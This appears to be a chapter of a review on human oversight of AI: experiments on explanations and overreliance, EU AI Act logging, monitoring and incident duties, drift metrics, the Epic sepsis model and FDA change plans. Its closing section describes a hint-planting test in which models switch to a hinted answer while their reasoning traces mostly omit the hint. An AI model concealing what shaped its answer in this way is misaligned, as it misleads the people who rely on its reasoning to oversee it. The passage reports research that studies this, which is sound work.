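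### Can people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identified a weakness in earlier experiments that had favoured explanations. The AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so an explanation could raise accuracy simply by leading people to defer to the AI. In a study of loan defaults, AI assistance closed only about two-thirds of the gap between unaided human performance and the AI's, so letting the AI decide alone would have produced better results.

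Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. In their experiments, 1,626 online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. No type of explanation, whether written by a person or a program, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

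Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. The averages concealed this difference. On the book reviews, such explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

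*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference to either comparison.

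Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, people 81% and the two together 90%. People who know a subject well are probably also better at judging when to ignore the AI.

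This is awkward for human oversight, because an organisation usually buys a system it believes is better than its staff. The bank may still have reason to keep its loan officers. The experiments mostly measured average performance on a narrow task, and an officer may have other duties, such as hearing an applicant's objections. Where the law requires a person to take part, that person usually decides better with AI than alone. But the bank cannot assume that adding an officer makes the model's decisions more accurate.

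### When people can see the whole model

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation that could misreport its calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether such a model also helps people notice mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula, with either two or eight inputs, and others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

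People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartments tested whether people would catch the formula's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones raised the price by $700,000. People who saw the formula had enough information to recognize that this was absurd, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who did not see it.

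Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning improved people's estimates, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't.

The researchers could set the trap because they could read the formula and see that it overvalued bathrooms. An interpretable model can therefore be very useful to an auditor looking for faults but of little help to a loan officer working through the day's applications. A regulator who requires such a model to help auditors should not count on it to improve loan officers' decisions.

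### Language models that explain themselves

Unlike a heatmap, a language model can write a fluent argument for a diagnosis. Recent trials suggest that such explanations can help doctors, though it is less clear that they help doctors find errors.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from the language model GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more often than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

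Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give this little support. When the diagnosis and the accompanying explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step advice and 30.6% of the plain advice. The comparison is rough because the cases were not identical across groups. The gain may have come mainly from doctors accepting more of the correct diagnoses.

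The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. Reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the advice. It had no significant effect when they considered only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every one, although this removed many cases where good advice could have made a difference.

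The ranked list did worst when its top diagnosis was wrong, even though doctors often list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis 63.3% of the time when the reasons given were correct and 80.0% of the time when the reasons were also wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that varied how much detail people received. People relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8% of trials when they saw a single overall recommendation, 63.9% when it came with a written explanation, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice from each type of data. The added information changed how often people followed the advice but did not change how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

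Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. If the four groups were about the same size, these figures imply that the advice was right 75% of the time. In that case, people overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, only slightly better than Anna did. Someone who accepted all the advice, as Carla did, would have scored 75% and beaten the best group.

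A much larger body of results also supports the earlier findings. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 units. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 units below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

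This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is encouraging, but the same result would appear if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from other studies in many ways. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

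Giving doctors a language model does not guarantee that they will perform better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model missed most of that benefit because they relied on it too little or used it poorly, and this problem may need a different remedy from overreliance.

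### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

An explanation is usually an argument for the answer it accompanies. Bansal and colleagues wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer to the logic questions, including the wrong ones. Wrong answers were easy to argue for, so participants could not tell from a plausible argument alone whether the AI was right, though the argument could still make them more confident. Psychologists have found that explanations from people can also persuade even when they are wrong.

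Checking also takes effort, sometimes as much as doing the task again. A radiologist verifying a paragraph about a tumour has to study the scan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A person in a hurry may reasonably decide that a usually accurate system isn't worth checking, and will then miss its errors.

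Some explanations don't give people a way to check the model's judgment. If a loan officer reads that income took 0.5 points off an applicant's score, she can confirm that the income is low, but not that 0.5 is the right penalty. Explanations can also be unfaithful, so even a fact she can verify in the applicant's file may not be what influenced the model.

The overseer may also be unable to recognise the right answer. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which unaided physicians chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. The researchers had picked complex cases on which their model also did badly, so the figure is not typical, but hospitals most need someone to correct the model in such cases.

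Expertise helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but it is still a poor safeguard for patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

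### Designs that did better, and what they cost

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. The first group includes "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price every apartment before they saw the model. People who then saw the model's formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. Asking for a first estimate is promising, but everyone in the experiment made one, so other changes to the set-up could have played a part. Participants could also see their earlier guess, which may have kept them from drifting towards the model's.

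If a loan officer needs four minutes to reach her own first decision and handles 40 applications a day, she spends two hours and forty minutes a day on first decisions. Little of this time is extra if she was already supposed to read the files, but if the bank bought the model so that she wouldn't have to, the safeguard removes much of the time saved. The bank could reasonably require first decisions only for applications with scores near the cut-off or for a random sample.

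**Warnings about unusual cases.** The warning about bathrooms has better experimental support because the researchers assigned it at random. It also takes only seconds to read. However, it is hard to know when to show it. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, whereas a bank would need a second program to detect unusual applications, and that program would miss some.

Bansal and colleagues found that a simple confidence figure did as well as any explanation they tried, and it takes almost no time to read. The figure has to match how often the model is right, and they had to correct theirs because at first it did not. They also tried a display that gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer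 did not help them find a better one.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites a diabetes-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. This is better evidence for explanations than most, but the explanations came with a prompt to think about them.

**Explanations that are easy to check.** Explanations helped people judge the book reviews even when the AI was wrong, in a task where they could compare a few highlighted words with a short text. A bank could make its explanations similarly easy to check. "The model counted no income for March" beside a link to the March payslip lets an officer find an error in seconds, while a chart of 30 Shapley values does not. The design seems sensible, but the book reviews are weak evidence for it because the mistakes were already easy to see.

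The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' trial averaged 189 words, against 63 for the plain advice. At an ordinary reading speed, the extra words add about half a minute per case, before the radiologist checks anything.

**Dividing the work.** An organisation can give the person and the AI the parts of a decision that each does better, instead of asking the person to approve the AI's whole decision. For example, software could extract figures from an applicant's accounts while the officer judges whether an irregular income is likely to continue. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing tasks this way was associated with better results, though again the comparison does not show that the division caused them. Dividing the work would also change the officer's job from catching errors to making part of the decision, which is probably a better use of her knowledge.

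### How far the findings reach

Many of the participants were online workers with no training in the task and little at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee, which was $2.50 in the first two experiments. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for accuracy, but a beer review took about 17 seconds and a mistake cost five cents. A loan officer who may have to justify a refusal has more reason to check the AI's advice, but she also has more files, more interruptions and perhaps a manager pressing her to finish.

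The trials with clinicians test people with relevant expertise, but the setting is still artificial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks, not consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information. No patient is harmed if a doctor gets a written case wrong. The evidence from doctors and online workers also applies only loosely to judges and benefits caseworkers, who may never learn whether a decision was right.

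Researchers also have to include many errors in a short experiment to get enough data. In Jabbour's trial, half the AI-assisted cases came from a biased model, whereas a working system might be wrong once in a hundred cases. An hour-long experiment cannot show whether people would become much less watchful after weeks of correct answers or would instead learn from colleagues where the system fails.

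Some favourable results come from studies that could not have found overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found the improvement its title describes, but it showed participants only correct advice. Study quality is also a wider problem. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

Evidence from real clinics is somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had just adopted a language model's assessments. A program did little better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had used the chatbot. Wholesale copying therefore seems unlikely, but similar notes do not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. To learn that, a hospital would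 have to record which outputs its staff accepted and later find out which of those were wrong.

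## Monitoring a system after release

A hospital that wants to know how often its doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI system needs to record every output and, later, what was actually wrong with each patient. Monitoring mostly consists of keeping such records and acting on them. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, and it requires their providers to study how the systems perform, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw systems that go wrong.

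### From logs to corrective action

**Logs.** Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, but has no such list for loan models. A useful log for a loan model would contain the application as the model received it, the model's version, the score, and whether the loan officer overruled it, because nobody could reconstruct a decision from times and scores alone.

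Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Loans often take longer than that to go bad, so a bank that deletes its logs after six months may lose the inputs before it learns the outcome.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Some of the data may be held only by the deployer. For example, a firm that sells a loan model to a bank doesn't see which borrowers repay, but the bank does. Article 72 says only that deployers "may" supply data, so the firm's contract with the bank should require the bank to share its repayment data.

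**Incident reports.** The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*.

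| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

*The days run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.*

These are outer limits. In an ordinary case, the provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

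A loan model that unlawfully disadvantages women could cause a serious incident, because it may breach equality law. One that has only become less accurate probably would not, so gradual deterioration can fall outside the reporting rules. The boundary is also unclear in individual cases. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vague, which matters because the procedure depends on someone first deciding that an incident is serious.

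Medical devices have a narrower rule. Under the AI Act, their providers report only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. Some other reports go to a different authority. If a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, for example, it reports to the Commission's AI Office. (Incidents involving the general-purpose models themselves come under separate rules, which the next section covers.)

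The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by August 2025. It published a draft that September, but the final version had still not appeared after the July 2026 amendment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the Act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a deployer that cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours, takes on the provider's duties. A hospital would therefore need to know how to file a report itself.

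**Corrective action.** After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* also explains. Retraining the model right away might overwrite the evidence, but the provider can largely avoid this by saving a copy of the faulty version first.

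Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if no incident has occurred. Monitoring is valuable mainly because it can alert the provider to a possible breach before anyone is hurt.

### A binding template becomes guidance

The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment, removed the Commission's power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template that providers do not have to use.

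The argument for the change is that it gives providers flexibility. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it was one of several measures to reduce burdens on business. The amendment's introductory text adds that providers can now design monitoring to suit their organisation. The argument has some merit, because a firm that makes X-ray software has to watch for new scanners, while one that scores loans has to watch for recessions. A form general enough for both might require very little of either.

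A binding template would have set a minimum for monitoring plans. Without one, a provider can write that it will "review customer feedback every quarter", and an inspector who thinks this is too little has to argue the point. Inspectors will also find it harder to compare plans, and small firms lose the assurance that completing a form would have given them. A better compromise would have been a short compulsory core, in which every provider stated what it measures, how often, and what result would make it act.

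The guidance is also due only three months before the rules for listed uses take effect, and a careful provider will already have written its plan by then. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to align their monitoring with the guidance, though it has not yet been published.

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of what the change saves. The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save €297 million to €433 million. It did no formal impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, although a binding template and a voluntary one seem to be two such options.

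### When Articles 72 and 73 apply

Both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the same date. The two articles are in Chapter IX, along with the right to an explanation in Article 86, and the amended Article 113 does not postpone that chapter. Articles 12 and 20 are postponed, so on paper a provider must already report incidents but need not yet have a system that keeps logs.

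The amendment seems to have brought forward the monitoring and incident reporting duties for AI in regulated products. The original Article 113 delayed the product class and "the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The new wording delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, so monitoring and incident reporting apply from the general date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reads the amendment this way, though this would be an odd result for a law intended to give companies more time.

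In non-binding slides for national officials, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the European Commission reasoned that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, the same objection already raised against Article 86. Duties elsewhere in the Act might therefore apply already but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides discussed the Omnibus proposal and used Article 86 as their example, but the final law postpones the same three sections as the proposal.

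The argument is stronger for monitoring than for explanations. Article 72 requires a provider to check that its system continues to meet requirements that don't yet apply. The plan for doing this is part of documentation that the provider doesn't yet have to write. Article 73 depends less on the postponed rules, because a company can report a death without a technical standard or a log, but it also covers only high-risk systems. In practice, providers can probably expect enforcement of both articles from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

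Older systems may never come under either article. The European Union has clarified that the exemption for systems already on the market covers every copy of the same type and model. A firm that sells its loan model to one bank in November 2027 can keep selling it to other banks for years under the exemption, unless it changes the design significantly. If retraining the model on recent loans counted as a significant change, the firm would have to meet the full high-risk rules to fix a deteriorating model, and might leave it alone instead.

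### What a monitoring team measures

Drift is a change, after release, in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the outcome it predicts. The Act does not prescribe how to measure drift.

Monitoring would compare the inputs with the data the developers used to build the model. A sudden rise in applications with no recorded income might mean that the applicants have changed, or that the link to the payroll database has broken.

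**Accuracy** is how often the model's predictions are right. Because few borrowers default, analysts often check the model's ranking instead, which means measuring how often it gives a higher risk to a borrower who later defaults than to one who repays.

**Calibration** is how closely the predicted risks match the real ones. Of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted default risk of 4%, about 40 should default. A model can lose its calibration while still ranking people correctly. If a recession doubles everyone's risk, people whom the model puts at 2%, 4% and 8% are really at 4%, 8% and 16%. Their order is the same, so a test of ranking would show no change. But a bank that lends to anyone with a predicted risk below 5% would now be lending to people with a real risk of 8%.

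The bank would also compare **groups**, such as men and women, on each of these measures and on how often it refuses them. It often lacks data on ethnicity or health. The July amendment lets deployers process such sensitive information where strictly necessary to detect bias, under strict safeguards, but does not require them to look for it. Small numbers also make comparisons unreliable. If the model gets 10% of a group wrong and only 50 members apply each month, the monthly error rate will often vary between 2% and 18% by chance.

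### The population stability index, and what it misses

Banks commonly measure changes in inputs with the population stability index. An analyst divides the applicants into classes, and compares each class's expected share with its actual share:

PSI = sum of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose that when the developers built the loan model, 50% of applicants had permanent jobs, 30% had temporary jobs and 20% were self-employed. A year later, 35% of applicants have permanent jobs, 30% have temporary jobs and 35% are self-employed.

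| Applicants | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Temporary job | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-employed | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The index is about 0.14. Every product is positive or zero, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign, so a fall in one class cannot cancel a rise in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is unimportant, one between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth investigating, and a higher one requires action. These limits are conventions, and the result also depends on how the analyst divides the data into classes.

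An index of 0.14 does not measure how much accuracy the model has lost because of the change. If the model is wrong about 20% of self-employed applicants and 10% of everyone else, its overall error rate rises from 12% to 13.5%. If it were equally accurate for all three classes, the index would still be 0.14 but the overall error rate would not change.

More seriously, the index can be zero while the model fails. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a change in tax law makes self-employed people's incomes less secure, and their default rate rises from 5% to 15%. The applications and their scores look the same as before, but the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. The bank cannot detect this change without knowing which borrowers repaid.

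### When outcomes arrive late or never

A bank may have to wait a year or two to learn whether borrowers default. If its lending model starts to fail in January, the bank may not have clear evidence until the following winter, after using the model for another year of loans. The bank can look at early signs, such as a missed first payment, but these may not predict eventual default equally well for every kind of borrower.

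A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses reliable self-employed people, those refusals lead to no defaults, so the bank sees no errors. Similarly, an employer can't observe how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. In both cases, the missing outcomes are those of the people with the most reason to complain.

A bank could get some evidence of whether its model refuses people who would repay by lending to a small random sample of them. If it made 50 such loans of €5,000 and 30% defaulted, it would lose at most €75,000, which a large lender might accept to get this information. A hospital can't experiment so freely with patients, but it can sometimes have specialists review a random sample of the cases that its system did not flag. This takes staff time but puts nobody at risk.

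### How a system distorts the evidence about itself

Even complete outcome records can mislead, because people act on the system's predictions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Doctors respond quickly and prevent 30 of those cases. The records show 100 alerts and ten cases of sepsis, so the model appears to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. Preventing more cases would make it appear even less accurate.

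Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. Retraining can make it worse. In the new records, patients of this kind seldom develop sepsis because doctors treat them early, so a program retrained on those records may stop flagging them. If doctors then stop treating them early, sepsis cases will rise again.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may lead doctors to order more tests, and the tests may reveal mild cases that the doctors would otherwise have missed. More of the flagged patients then have a recorded diagnosis, so more of the alerts are counted as correct.

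The cleanest evidence comes from running a model before launch without showing anyone its predictions. After launch, a hospital could withhold some alerts at random, but few ethics committees would allow this for a deadly illness if they believed the alerts worked. The hospital can at least record which patients were treated because of an alert, so that analysts don't automatically count them as false alarms.

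### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company, sells electronic health record software to hospitals. The software included a model that calculated a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although little independent evidence about its performance was publicly available.

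Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in June 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range.

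The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. It missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of the total. Doctors had already noticed many of the patients it identified. Alerts were most likely to help patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

The model also ranked patients poorly. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it gave the higher score to the patient who would develop sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

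Epic disputed the conclusions. It said that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach, left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. It also cited a study at another health system, Prisma Health, that associated the model with fewer deaths.

The point about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The 63% also does not depend on a threshold, because it measures only the order of the scores. Epic's reference to Prisma is fairer. A hospital may save lives with a mediocre model if the alerts prompt staff to look again at patients, and a study of old records cannot measure that benefit. But deaths can also fall for other reasons, such as a general campaign against sepsis.

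The pandemic had shown how quickly such a model's behaviour can change. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because Covid-19 patients were setting off too many. Wong and other researchers later counted alerts at 24 American hospitals. In the first weeks of the pandemic, patient numbers fell by 35% but alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Nobody can tell from these figures how many alerts were wrong, because the remaining patients were sicker. But a hospital can count alerts on the same day, without waiting for diagnoses, and a doubling in the share of patients with alerts is a good reason to investigate.

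In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. It also made the model less reliant on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Relying on those orders had been a serious flaw, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

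A second Michigan study, published in 2024, found that much of the original model's apparent skill came from such clues, which reflected what doctors already thought. When the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

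The overhaul also shifted the job of checking the model to individual hospitals. If each hospital trains its own version, good results at one are little evidence of how the model will perform at another, so each needs to test it on its own patients. A university hospital with a team of data scientists can do this, but a small rural hospital would probably need help from Epic, the company that sells the model.

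### Planned changes to medical devices

Monitoring achieves little if the maker cannot fix the problems it reveals. American medical device law used to make fixes slow, since a significant change to a device generally needed a new application to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency express authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a company describe future changes when it first applies and then make them without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

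A plan has three parts. For software that detects strokes on brain scans, they might look like this:

1. **The changes.** The company will retrain the model once a year on images from new types of scanner.
2. **The protocol.** It sets out which images it will collect, how it will retrain and test the model, and the results a new version must achieve, such as finding at least 90% of strokes without doing worse for any age group. It also describes how it will release the update and inform hospitals.
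3. **The impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk that a model retrained for new scanners will do worse on old ones.

If the new version finds only 88% of strokes, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot use the plan to turn the software into a tumour detector, because the device must keep its intended use.

The main advantage is speed, because patients don't have to wait for another review before they benefit from a correction. The main risk is that the FDA approves a procedure without seeing its results, so the outcome depends on how demanding the protocol is and whether the company follows it honestly. A plan also covers only foreseen changes, so the stroke company could not use this one to repair a fault unrelated to scanners.

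The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, in Osborne Clarke's copy, covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The Act may therefore also allow a provider that documents its retraining in advance to update a system without a new assessment.

An approved plan for changes does not guarantee that anyone will notice when a change is needed. The FDA has started to address this. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that applications describe, where appropriate, how a company will monitor an AI device's performance after release. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public for their experience of measuring how such devices perform in real use, including which measures and data sources they rely on, what should trigger a closer look, and how users' behaviour affects the results. It did not propose new duties. The questions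 suggest that, after authorising more than a thousand AI devices, the agency still had no settled method for finding out whether they continue to work.

### How many organisations monitor their systems

The best figures come from hospitals. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them, which suggests that expertise and money matter as much as willingness.

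Those figures may overstate how much hospitals monitor their models, because a single test before launch would count. The following year's survey also asked about evaluation after installation, and the US health department's analysis found that about four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported some. That is encouraging, but a hospital could give the same answer whether it checked one model once or all of its models every month. Nobody inspected the hospitals' records to verify their answers, either.

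Public agencies seem to know less about their systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their use of AI and published the results in October 2024. The organisations reported 433 systems, including experiments and systems no longer in use. For about a third of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system performed as expected, and they had not assessed the risks of more than half of all 433 systems. Some of these systems do minor office work, where not knowing these things does little harm.

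Legal duties do not necessarily produce visible results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor check certain recruitment software for bias every year, and to publish a summary. Researchers who examined the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 found 18 published audits. Some of the other 373 employers will have used no such software, and the law lets each employer judge whether its software is covered, so they were not all breaking the law. But a job applicant who visits one of their websites cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law does not apply, or has never checked its software for bias.

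## Explaining and monitoring general-purpose models

A loan model does one job, so a bank can list its inputs and later compare its predictions with what borrowers repaid. A general-purpose model, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, may be used both to summarise a patient's notes and to write software. Its input is whatever text someone gives it, and its output may run to pages. This makes the model harder to explain and monitor, and a hospital or bank that builds on it usually has to rely on the developer for both.

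### Why attributions do not carry over

Feature attribution assigned one share of the decision to the refused applicant's income and another to her missed payment. Suppose the bank instead gives a language model her 300-word letter and asks whether to lend to her. Each word is then an input. An exact Shapley calculation would have to consider every possible set of words, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

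A program could estimate the shares, but they would mean less than they did for the loan formula. If the program removes "never" from the letter's sentence "I have never missed a payment", it reverses a fact instead of leaving one out. The output is also harder to explain. The shares for the loan formula added up to a single number, but a language model makes a new prediction for each word it writes, so a 200-word answer contains at least 200 results to explain.

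An answer may also depend partly on information that is not in the input. A model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may rely on the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which it learned in training. An attribution can assign importance to "Dallas" and "capital", but not to "Texas", because that word is not in the prompt.

Counterfactual tests transfer better to language models. The bank can change the income in the letter from €40,000 to €50,000 and run the model again. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the bank would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model recommended a loan. It would then know whether income mattered, but not how the model used it. To learn that, people mostly use the model's reasoning trace or research on its internal calculations.

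### Planting a hint

Nothing guarantees that a reasoning trace faithfully shows how a model reached its answer, although it looks like an ideal explanation because it is in plain language and concerns the case at hand. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that developers have models write out their reasoning mainly because this improves the answers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested this by planting hints. The test works as follows:

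1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is not evidence of faithfulness.

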